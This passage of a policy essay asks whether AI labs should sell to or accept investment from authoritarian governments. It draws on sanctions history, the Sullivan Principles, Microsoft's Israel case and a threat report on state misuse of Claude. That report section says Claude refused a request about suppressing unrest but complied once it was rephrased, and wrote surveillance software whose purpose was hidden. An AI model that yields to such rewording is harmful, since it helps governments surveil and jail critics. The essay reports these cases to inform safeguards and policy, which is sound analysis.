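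The data come largely from public announcements, so they leave out secret deals, and American companies may have been less willing to announce sales to dictators. Leaving the United States out of the comparison produced similar results for China. In a commentary on this research, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) called for regulation that would let facial recognition spread without helping countries become more autocratic.

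### From cameras to language models

All these data predate the wide use of language models. A camera system can establish that someone attended a protest, whereas a language model can read what that person wrote beforehand, summarise it for an officer and draft the charges. The effect on repression could therefore be larger than in these studies.

AI may also help rulers less than they hope. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, accepts that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run, but doubts that it can reliably predict dissent. It describes governments alternating between tight control and sudden loosening, and advises democracy activists to challenge the "panopticon bluff", the impression that the state sees everything.

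Arithmetic supports some of this doubt. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of ten million are organising protests, and a system catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. The police would get a list of 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people. Checking the list at an hour per person would take about 50 officers a year.

A language model could do much of that checking overnight, which might remove one of the main limits on mass surveillance. A sufficiently cruel government may also skip the checking and detain most of the people flagged, as police did in Xinjiang.

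### The Sullivan Principles

Governments and companies have long argued that doing business with a repressive state will improve it. Lawrence Summers, then US treasury secretary, said in 1999 that economic development tends to bring democracy and that nothing spurs it better than joining the global market (quoted in Beraja et al.). South Africa under apartheid is an unusually clear test of this idea because Leon Sullivan, who set the terms for companies to stay there, eventually gave up on them.

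Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and immediately tried to get the company out of South Africa. He failed, and in 1977 he persuaded General Motors and 11 other companies to sign a code of conduct instead. It required them to desegregate their workplaces, pay equal wages for equal work, and train and promote black employees. Schmidt's *One Step—in the Wrong Direction*, a critique of the code, reports that 144 of about 350 American companies in South Africa had signed by October 1981. They employed about 83,000 people of all races, in a country of roughly 30 million.

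The code had more substance than many voluntary promises. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986) reports that the companies paid an annual fee and that a consulting firm, Arthur D. Little, rated each one every year. Sullivan also required companies to recognize black trade unions in 1984, according to The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*, and to work against unjust laws outside their factories the following year. In May 1985 he said he would ask every American company to leave South Africa if the government did not abolish apartheid within two years.

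Sullivan kept his word. On June 3, 1987, three days after the deadline, he called on the nearly 200 remaining companies to leave South Africa within nine months and asked the United States to impose an embargo. The Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* reports that he still considered the code "a catalyst for change" in the workplace. But the main pillars of apartheid remained, and black South Africans still could not vote.

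Many companies disagreed. A council of 104 chief executives said its members would keep following the principles as long as they stayed in South Africa, and the Reagan administration argued that American firms were needed more than ever. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, a Zulu leader who headed one of the black homelands, accused Sullivan of giving up on what companies could still achieve, according to South African History Online's *Right intentions — wrong move*. Sullivan had agonised over what would happen to black workers. Other black leaders, including Archbishop Desmond Tutu, supported sanctions.

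The companies could change their own workplaces because they ran them, but the government decided who could vote. Similarly, an AI lab can stop a ministry from using its model to compile a list of dissidents, but doing so gives the ministry no reason to hold elections.

Sullivan avoided the drift that kept some sections of Médecins Sans Frontières in the Rwandan refugee camps. He announced a condition and a deadline in advance, and he did not redefine the goal when the government missed the deadline.

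### The boycott of South Africa

More than 100 American companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the 18 months before Sullivan's call. Universities, churches and pension funds had been selling their shares in companies that stayed, and by 1987 more than 50 American cities and counties were refusing to buy those companies' products.

In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) tested whether investors thought this pressure mattered by looking at how share prices moved on news of a new law, a shareholder campaign or a company's departure. If investors expect an event to cost a company a lot of money, its shares should fall relative to the market. They found little discernible effect on banks and companies with South African operations, because those operations were a small part of their business.

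Share prices, though, measure a boycott's effect on the companies' owners, not on the government. Even if IBM could leave South Africa with little loss of profit, losing IBM's computers might still have hurt the government a great deal. A boycott can also work through politics. The campaign helped persuade Congress to impose sanctions in 1986 over President Reagan's veto.

Lenders probably did more damage than shareholders. In the summer of 1985, with South Africa under a state of emergency, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to borrowers there. Other banks followed, the currency plunged, and the government suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. The banks were worried about losing money as well as about their reputations, so pressure from activists only partly explains their decision.

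In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress and released Nelson Mandela. By then, besides sanctions, the government had faced years of revolt in the townships, and the end of the Cold War had weakened its claim to be holding off communism. Nobody can say with confidence how much sanctions hastened the change.

The share-price evidence suggests that a lab's refusal to sell shares to a Gulf fund is unlikely to change how the government behaves, for example by getting prisoners released. When activists sold their shares, other investors bought them, and MGX could similarly have invested elsewhere if Anthropic had turned it away. A lab may still have good reasons to refuse, such as not wanting to profit from stolen wealth.

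### When sanctions work

Most systematic research on outside pressure concerns sanctions by governments. In the best-known survey, the economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined about 200 episodes since the First World War and judged roughly a third at least partly successful. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, such as the release of a prisoner, and about 30 percent of the time when the aim was to replace or democratise a regime.

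The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes listed in an earlier edition of the survey and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, military force had settled the matter or the target had never really conceded. Both counts may also miss some successes, because a government that gives in to the threat of sanctions may never face them.

Sanctions tend to work better when the target depends heavily on trade with the country imposing them, and when the two countries are otherwise on good terms. An ally has more to lose and less reason to fear that one concession will lead to more demands. In November 2018 an Emirati court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British academic, to life in prison for spying. Britain, a close partner of the UAE, protested, and the UAE pardoned him within a week. But Hedges was a foreigner, and releasing him did not loosen the government's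 control over its own citizens.

Pressure can also backfire. Dursun Peksen, another political scientist, found in 2009 that governments tended to torture, kill and imprison more people after sanctions began. Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman later found that sanctions imposed specifically to promote democracy tended to precede democratic gains. Both results are hard to interpret, because countries impose sanctions on governments that are already in trouble or becoming more violent.

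A lab has much less power than a government imposing sanctions, since it can withhold only its own product. Sullivan similarly said an American embargo would work only if other countries joined, and he wanted Congress to consider penalties for any that replaced the lost American trade.

### Security agencies and the public

This evidence gives a lab no reason to expect that selling to a security agency will make the agency less repressive. The Chinese studies suggest the opposite, since better tools were associated with less protest and more arrests. A refusal can weaken repression only if the agency can't easily get the same capability elsewhere, and a complete surveillance system is more likely to be hard to replace than a model alone.

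Selling to the general public is different, because the customers include the people the government wants to control. But access to information may change less than its supporters hope. In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to get around internet censorship. Nearly half never used them, and those who did rarely looked at foreign news. Other students received both the tools and small rewards for answering quizzes about that news. They kept reading it after the rewards stopped, and became more critical of the government.

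A chatbot might reach more people than those tools did, because a student who asks for help with a history essay may learn something she wasn't looking for. This works only if the lab doesn't censor the answer. A lab that offers uncensored access can reasonably expect to inform some of its users, but not to democratise their country. Withdrawing would take a source of information away from those users and have very little effect on the police.

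Civil ministries are a harder case, because a better hospital or permit office may make an unelected ruler more popular and so help keep him in power. But in Xu's account, a ruler provides good public services when he has to win people's support and can't simply pick out his opponents. A lab that improves a hospital's services helps the patients as well as the ruler. It should be far more wary if the contract also connects the hospital's records to a police database.

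## Can conditions on a deal prevent misuse?

A lab that sells a records system to a hospital can prohibit police use in the contract. That clause protects patients only if the lab can detect violations and act on them. Amodei's case for Gulf money depends on two similar sets of limits. Anthropic's usage policy is supposed to restrain customers, and "purely financial" terms are supposed to restrain investors.

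### What a lab can see on its own servers

When someone asks Claude or ChatGPT a question, the model runs on computers that the lab owns or rents, which gives the lab several chances to stop misuse. The lab trains the model to refuse some requests and uses classifiers to scan conversations for signs of forbidden use. Investigators can then examine a suspicious account, connect it to others and close them all.

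Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes what the company's investigators found between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's usage policy forbids surveillance and profiling of people without their consent, as well as networks of fake accounts. The table lists the cases that Anthropic linked to the governments of Mali, China, Iran and the UAE, and to one company probably working for Gulf customers.

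| Place | Who used Claude | Purpose | How far the work had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | A consultant, probably in Bamako, working with the state intelligence service | Build a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | In use, on the agency's own computers |
| China | Probably a contractor for state security (low confidence) | Track Uyghurs in Syria and recruit informants | Already messaging targets |
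| China | A group that included a self-described state information security officer | Compile files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Producing daily reports |
| China | A city cyber-police unit, a police academy student and a state security bureau | Monitor petitioners, activists and exiles | Daily reports running; ten citizens named for "control" |
| China | Probably a contractor with government clients | Brief officials on dissidents and foreign news coverage | Processing 15 to 30 or more articles a day |
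| Iran | Two units linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies | Build surveillance software and profile opponents | At least one tool in use |
| Iran | People working in or for three state propaganda bodies | Plan and write covert propaganda | Some of it circulating on channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards |
| UAE | One user, linked with high confidence to government officials | Attack the Muslim Brotherhood and discredit UN critics | About 300 fake accounts active |
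| Gulf region | S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company | Sort social media users by location and politics | Pilot stage |

Anthropic closed the accounts in every case. None of these users had access to its most capable models, so governments evidently didn't need the newest AI to automate this work. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. One Chinese religious affairs unit that once needed many teams of analysts now runs thousands of investigations a month from a single office.

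The UAE case is the most awkward for Anthropic, because a fund linked to the Emirati state owns part of the company. Over hundreds of sessions, the user pursued a plan to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE has banned. The user wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and deliberately kept any mention of the UAE out of both speeches. The user also set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, profiled 18 members of the European Parliament, and compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony or the files reached anyone.

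Amodei had called commercial service in the Middle East a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic enforced its usage policy. Anthropic enforced the policy in this case, but only after the fake accounts were active. The user had a single account rather than a ministry's contract, so a ban on selling to Emirati security agencies would probably not have stopped this user.

### How much enforcement prevents

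Claude refused some of these requests. It declined to help with covert interrogation for the operation against Uyghurs, and it turned down the Iranian units when they openly asked for profiles or propaganda. But it wrote much of the Iranian units' surveillance software, because a request for a piece of software can look harmless if it doesn't reveal what the software is for. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest but complied when the user rephrased the request. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

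The share of expected harm that enforcement prevents is the chance that the lab notices the misuse multiplied by the share of the harm that closing the account can still prevent. Suppose the lab has an 80 percent chance of noticing. If it catches a project in its pilot stage, as Anthropic did with S2T, closing the account might prevent 90 percent of the harm, so enforcement would remove 72 percent of the expected harm. If the customer has already finished the software and can run it without the lab, closing the account might prevent only 10 percent of the harm, so enforcement would remove 8 percent of the expected harm.

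Mali is close to the second case. The consultant used Claude to design and write the system, called Lakana 360, but the finished product runs on a different model inside Mali. Anthropic could therefore stop further engineering work but could not switch the system off. Malian law requires a court order before anyone can obtain certain phone records, and the consultant designed the system to get around that requirement. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services abducting journalists and opposition figures.

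Nobody outside the company can estimate d, because the threat report covers only the most notable of the users Anthropic caught. Klein also told Axios that some banned users move to open models, which lowers s. Labs can partly make up for this by warning each other. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI reported that the same people had returned to its platform.

### When the model runs somewhere else

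A lab loses most of these advantages when its model runs inside another organisation's system. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 120 children. The US military was using Palantir's targeting system Maven, which used Claude to help find and rank targets. In June, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he told Bloomberg.

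Amodei nonetheless thought the military had followed Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Planners may have approved many of them in advance, but how well people could judge the targets depends on how many reviewed them and how long they had, and Anthropic apparently could not see either. The Pentagon was still investigating the strike in June, three months after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised a "thorough probe".

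Anthropic had recently defended its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance under pressure, risking a great deal of business to keep them in its Pentagon contract. Minab showed that the company could still be unable to check whether a customer was respecting its limits.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A company may be unable to check even the data on its own servers if it has promised not to look at it. In May 2025, after employees complained about Israel's use of its technology in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said two reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used the technology to harm people there. The reviews did not cover what customers did with Microsoft's software on their own machines, which the company said it could not see.

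On August 6 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud service to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the story and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The investigators had read Microsoft's emails, accounts and other business records, but not the customer's files. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

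Those privacy commitments protect many customers who have done nothing wrong, including dissidents. But a ministry could ask an AI lab for the same commitments and would then be much harder to monitor. A lab could keep strict privacy for ordinary users while requiring government customers to accept inspections.

The withdrawal may have done little to stop the surveillance. The Guardian, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, reported that the unit appears to have moved its recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the article. It also cited intelligence sources who said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment.

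Neither the United States nor Israel is usually classed as authoritarian, and Freedom House rates both "Free", though it rates Gaza and the West Bank "Not Free". IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* notes that Microsoft acted because of outside journalism and a legal review, not because of warnings from its own staff. Labs can expect less help from the press in an authoritarian state. An Emirati official, for example, would take an enormous risk by telling a reporter about a secret surveillance system.

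### Four ways to choose customers

Since a lab may not notice misuse in time, it also has to decide which customers to accept. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that Anthropic refuses any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where it does not offer its products, including China. Before this rule, Chinese companies could get access through subsidiaries in countries such as Singapore. Anthropic kept the rule even though it expected to lose revenue.

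Anthropic's rule would stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai but not an Emirati company. Anthropic adopted it because authoritarian governments can force companies to share data and help their intelligence services. An Emirati company could hardly refuse such a request either, and the chairman of G42, an Emirati company, is the UAE's national security adviser. The same reasoning would apply to many American partners, but the rule follows the US government's list of adversaries.

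A lab could instead refuse every customer in a country that V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy. This rule is simple and leaves little room for argument, but it would refuse an Emirati student as well as the secret police. It would also have allowed Microsoft's contract with the Israeli unit, because V-Dem doesn't class Israel as a closed autocracy. The Chinese and Iranian users in the threat report gained access to Claude even though Anthropic doesn't offer it in either country, so a country ban may stop honest customers more reliably than dishonest ones.

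A lab could judge a deal by which organisation will use the model and what for. It might refuse police forces and intelligence services in states without independent courts, and refuse anyone who wants to identify or track critics. Applying the rule about critics to democracies as well would have given a lab a reason to question the Israeli contract. But a customer can lie about the purpose, and a reseller may not say who its customers are.

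A human rights check before the sale can catch problems that a fixed rule misses. The lab studies who might suffer, whether they could complain safely and what would happen if the government changed the system's purpose. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should do this. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes a long-standing programme of such checks, but these did not prevent the Israeli unit's use of its cloud. In June 2026 the company said it would tighten its reviews before signing national security contracts, and repeat some reviews when a project or the political situation changes.

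Applied to four possible customers in the UAE, the rules give very different answers:

| Rule | A student | The food-permit office | Inception42's unnamed clients | A state security agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Ban on closed autocracies | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Test by agency and use | Allow | Allow | Wait until it names them | Refuse |
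| Human rights check | Allow | Probably allow, with limits | Depends on who they are | Very likely refuse |

The ownership rule leaves the usage policy as the only safeguard against misuse in the UAE. The test by agency and use comes closest to separating harmless customers from dangerous ones, but only if the lab knows who the customers are. A contract with a partner such as Inception42 would therefore have to require it to name each government client before that client gets access.

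### What investors can vote on

The danger from an investor is influence over the company, since owning shares doesn't by itself let anyone misuse a model. The founders' special share carries more votes than all of Anthropic's ordinary shares combined, and according to the prospectus, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two exceptions. If most of the seven founders can't agree on how to cast their special vote, it follows the split among the ordinary shares, so the other shareholders could decide the outcome. The special share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect most of the board, because its own special share never expires.

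MGX would have little power even then. By the earlier rough estimate, it paid about $7 billion for shares that were worth $27 billion by the end of the first day's trading, or about 1.5 percent of a company worth $1.76 trillion. The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly 10 percent of the company. Anthropic could also require Gulf funds to hold the kind of non-voting shares it has issued to strategic partners such as Amazon and Google, although it couldn't stop them from buying voting shares on the stock market.

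These arrangements keep investors from outvoting the founders, but they don't stop the founders from agreeing to an investor's request. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. So if the founders wanted to do MGX a favour and the employees agreed, no other body inside the company could reliably stop them.

### The hope of another investment

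Founder control does nothing about the soft power that worried Amodei in his memo. If a lab hopes an investor will invest again, the investor can influence it without calling a vote, because the lab will try to guess what might please the investor.

That worry was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Anthropic has roughly $235 billion after its share sale and can sell more shares to the public without asking a Gulf fund. Mowshowitz expects it to need even more computing power than it has already ordered, so it may still need a great deal of money. OpenAI is much more exposed because it is losing heavily and looking for Gulf investors.

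The threat report is some evidence that MGX's stake has not kept Anthropic silent about the UAE. In September 2026, shortly before its share sale, the company publicly linked an influence operation to UAE officials. MGX reportedly still bought more shares in that sale. But this is one case, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic left out or softened another. A lab could reduce that doubt by letting someone who owns no shares in it decide what it publishes about an investor's government.

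### Caps on money from one state

A lab can limit its dependence by capping the revenue it accepts from any one state. If Anthropic set the cap at 2 percent, it could accept about $1.4 billion a year from the UAE, based on its third-quarter revenue rate of about $68 billion a year. Losing all of that would cost less than 1 percent of the company's reserves each year, and Anthropic would replace it in about five days at the quarter's rate of growth. Apple earns more than 15 percent of its revenue in Greater China, which would be much harder to give up.

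The cap would have to treat state-owned companies as part of the state. If a permit office, ADNOC, Mubadala and G42 each supplied 1 percent of a lab's revenue, each contract would look small, but the same few officials could withdraw the combined 4 percent. A separate cap could limit the share of a funding round that comes from one government's funds.

Revenue caps reduce a government's leverage over the lab, but they don't reduce the harm its agencies do. A $1 million police contract could fall far below the cap and still help to jail hundreds of people. A revenue cap also wouldn't address OpenAI's potential dependence on data centres in Abu Dhabi, which could grow even if Emirati customers paid OpenAI very little.

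### Published contracts and outside audits

A published contract would let people outside the lab notice when a government breaks it. It should name the agencies that may use the model and for what purposes, though the lab could leave out the price. If the contract covered only food permits, an Emirati exile who learned that the police were using the system could point to the breach. A security agency would probably refuse to publish anything, but the lab would then at least know that it had to rely on its own monitoring. A lab that insists on publication may lose business to a rival that doesn't.

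Outside auditors can check uses that the public never hears about, but only with enough access. Microsoft's law firm had access to the company's records but did not open the Israeli customer's files. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticised the final report because nobody had examined what the military data contained. The digital rights group EFF had joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings. According to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*, shareholders had already rejected a proposal to make the company assess whether its human rights checks worked.

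An auditor for an AI lab could examine a random sample of a ministry's conversations without reading those of ordinary citizens. If 1 percent of the ministry's conversations involved abuse, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one abusive conversation. If only one in 10,000 did, the chance would fall to 3 percent, and the auditor would need a sample of about 30,000 to reach 95 percent. Random checks are therefore good for finding routine abuse, while classifiers and tips from victims are more likely to find a rare but severe case. The auditor also has to recognise the abuse, which may be difficult when each conversation covers only a small part of a project.

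The lab should not be able to dismiss an auditor for reporting bad news. A body that doesn't profit from the contract could appoint the auditor, and the lab could agree in advance to publish the auditor's conclusions.

### Exit conditions

An exit condition works best if people can easily tell whether it has been met. The Dutch section of Médecins Sans Frontières planned to leave the Rwandan camps if aid did more harm than good, but people could argue about that indefinitely. Leon Sullivan gave South Africa two years to end apartheid, so everyone could see when the deadline had passed. A lab could promise to suspend a government customer if its auditors found an official using the model to select critics for arrest, or if the government refused an audit or insisted on moving the model to servers the lab couldn't monitor. The last condition matters because governments may ask for more once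 a company is operating in their country.

The contract should let the lab suspend a service while it investigates. Microsoft disabled the Israeli unit's services 50 days after The Guardian's article, long after the unit had apparently moved its data. The contract could also require the customer to preserve records, although a government might ignore that clause.

A lab is more likely to carry out a threat when it has little to lose by doing so. Microsoft cut off specific services to one unit and kept its other business with Israel, including cybersecurity work. An AI lab could close a police account without taking ChatGPT or Claude away from students. But it should decide beforehand how much abuse by one agency would make it stop serving the rest of the government, or it could keep closing accounts one by one indefinitely.

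These conditions are much harder to apply to a data centre, because the chips stay behind when the lab leaves. An agreement made before construction might let the American operators shut down the equipment if the government broke the terms. They could do so only while the government let them into the building or allowed their remote controls to work.
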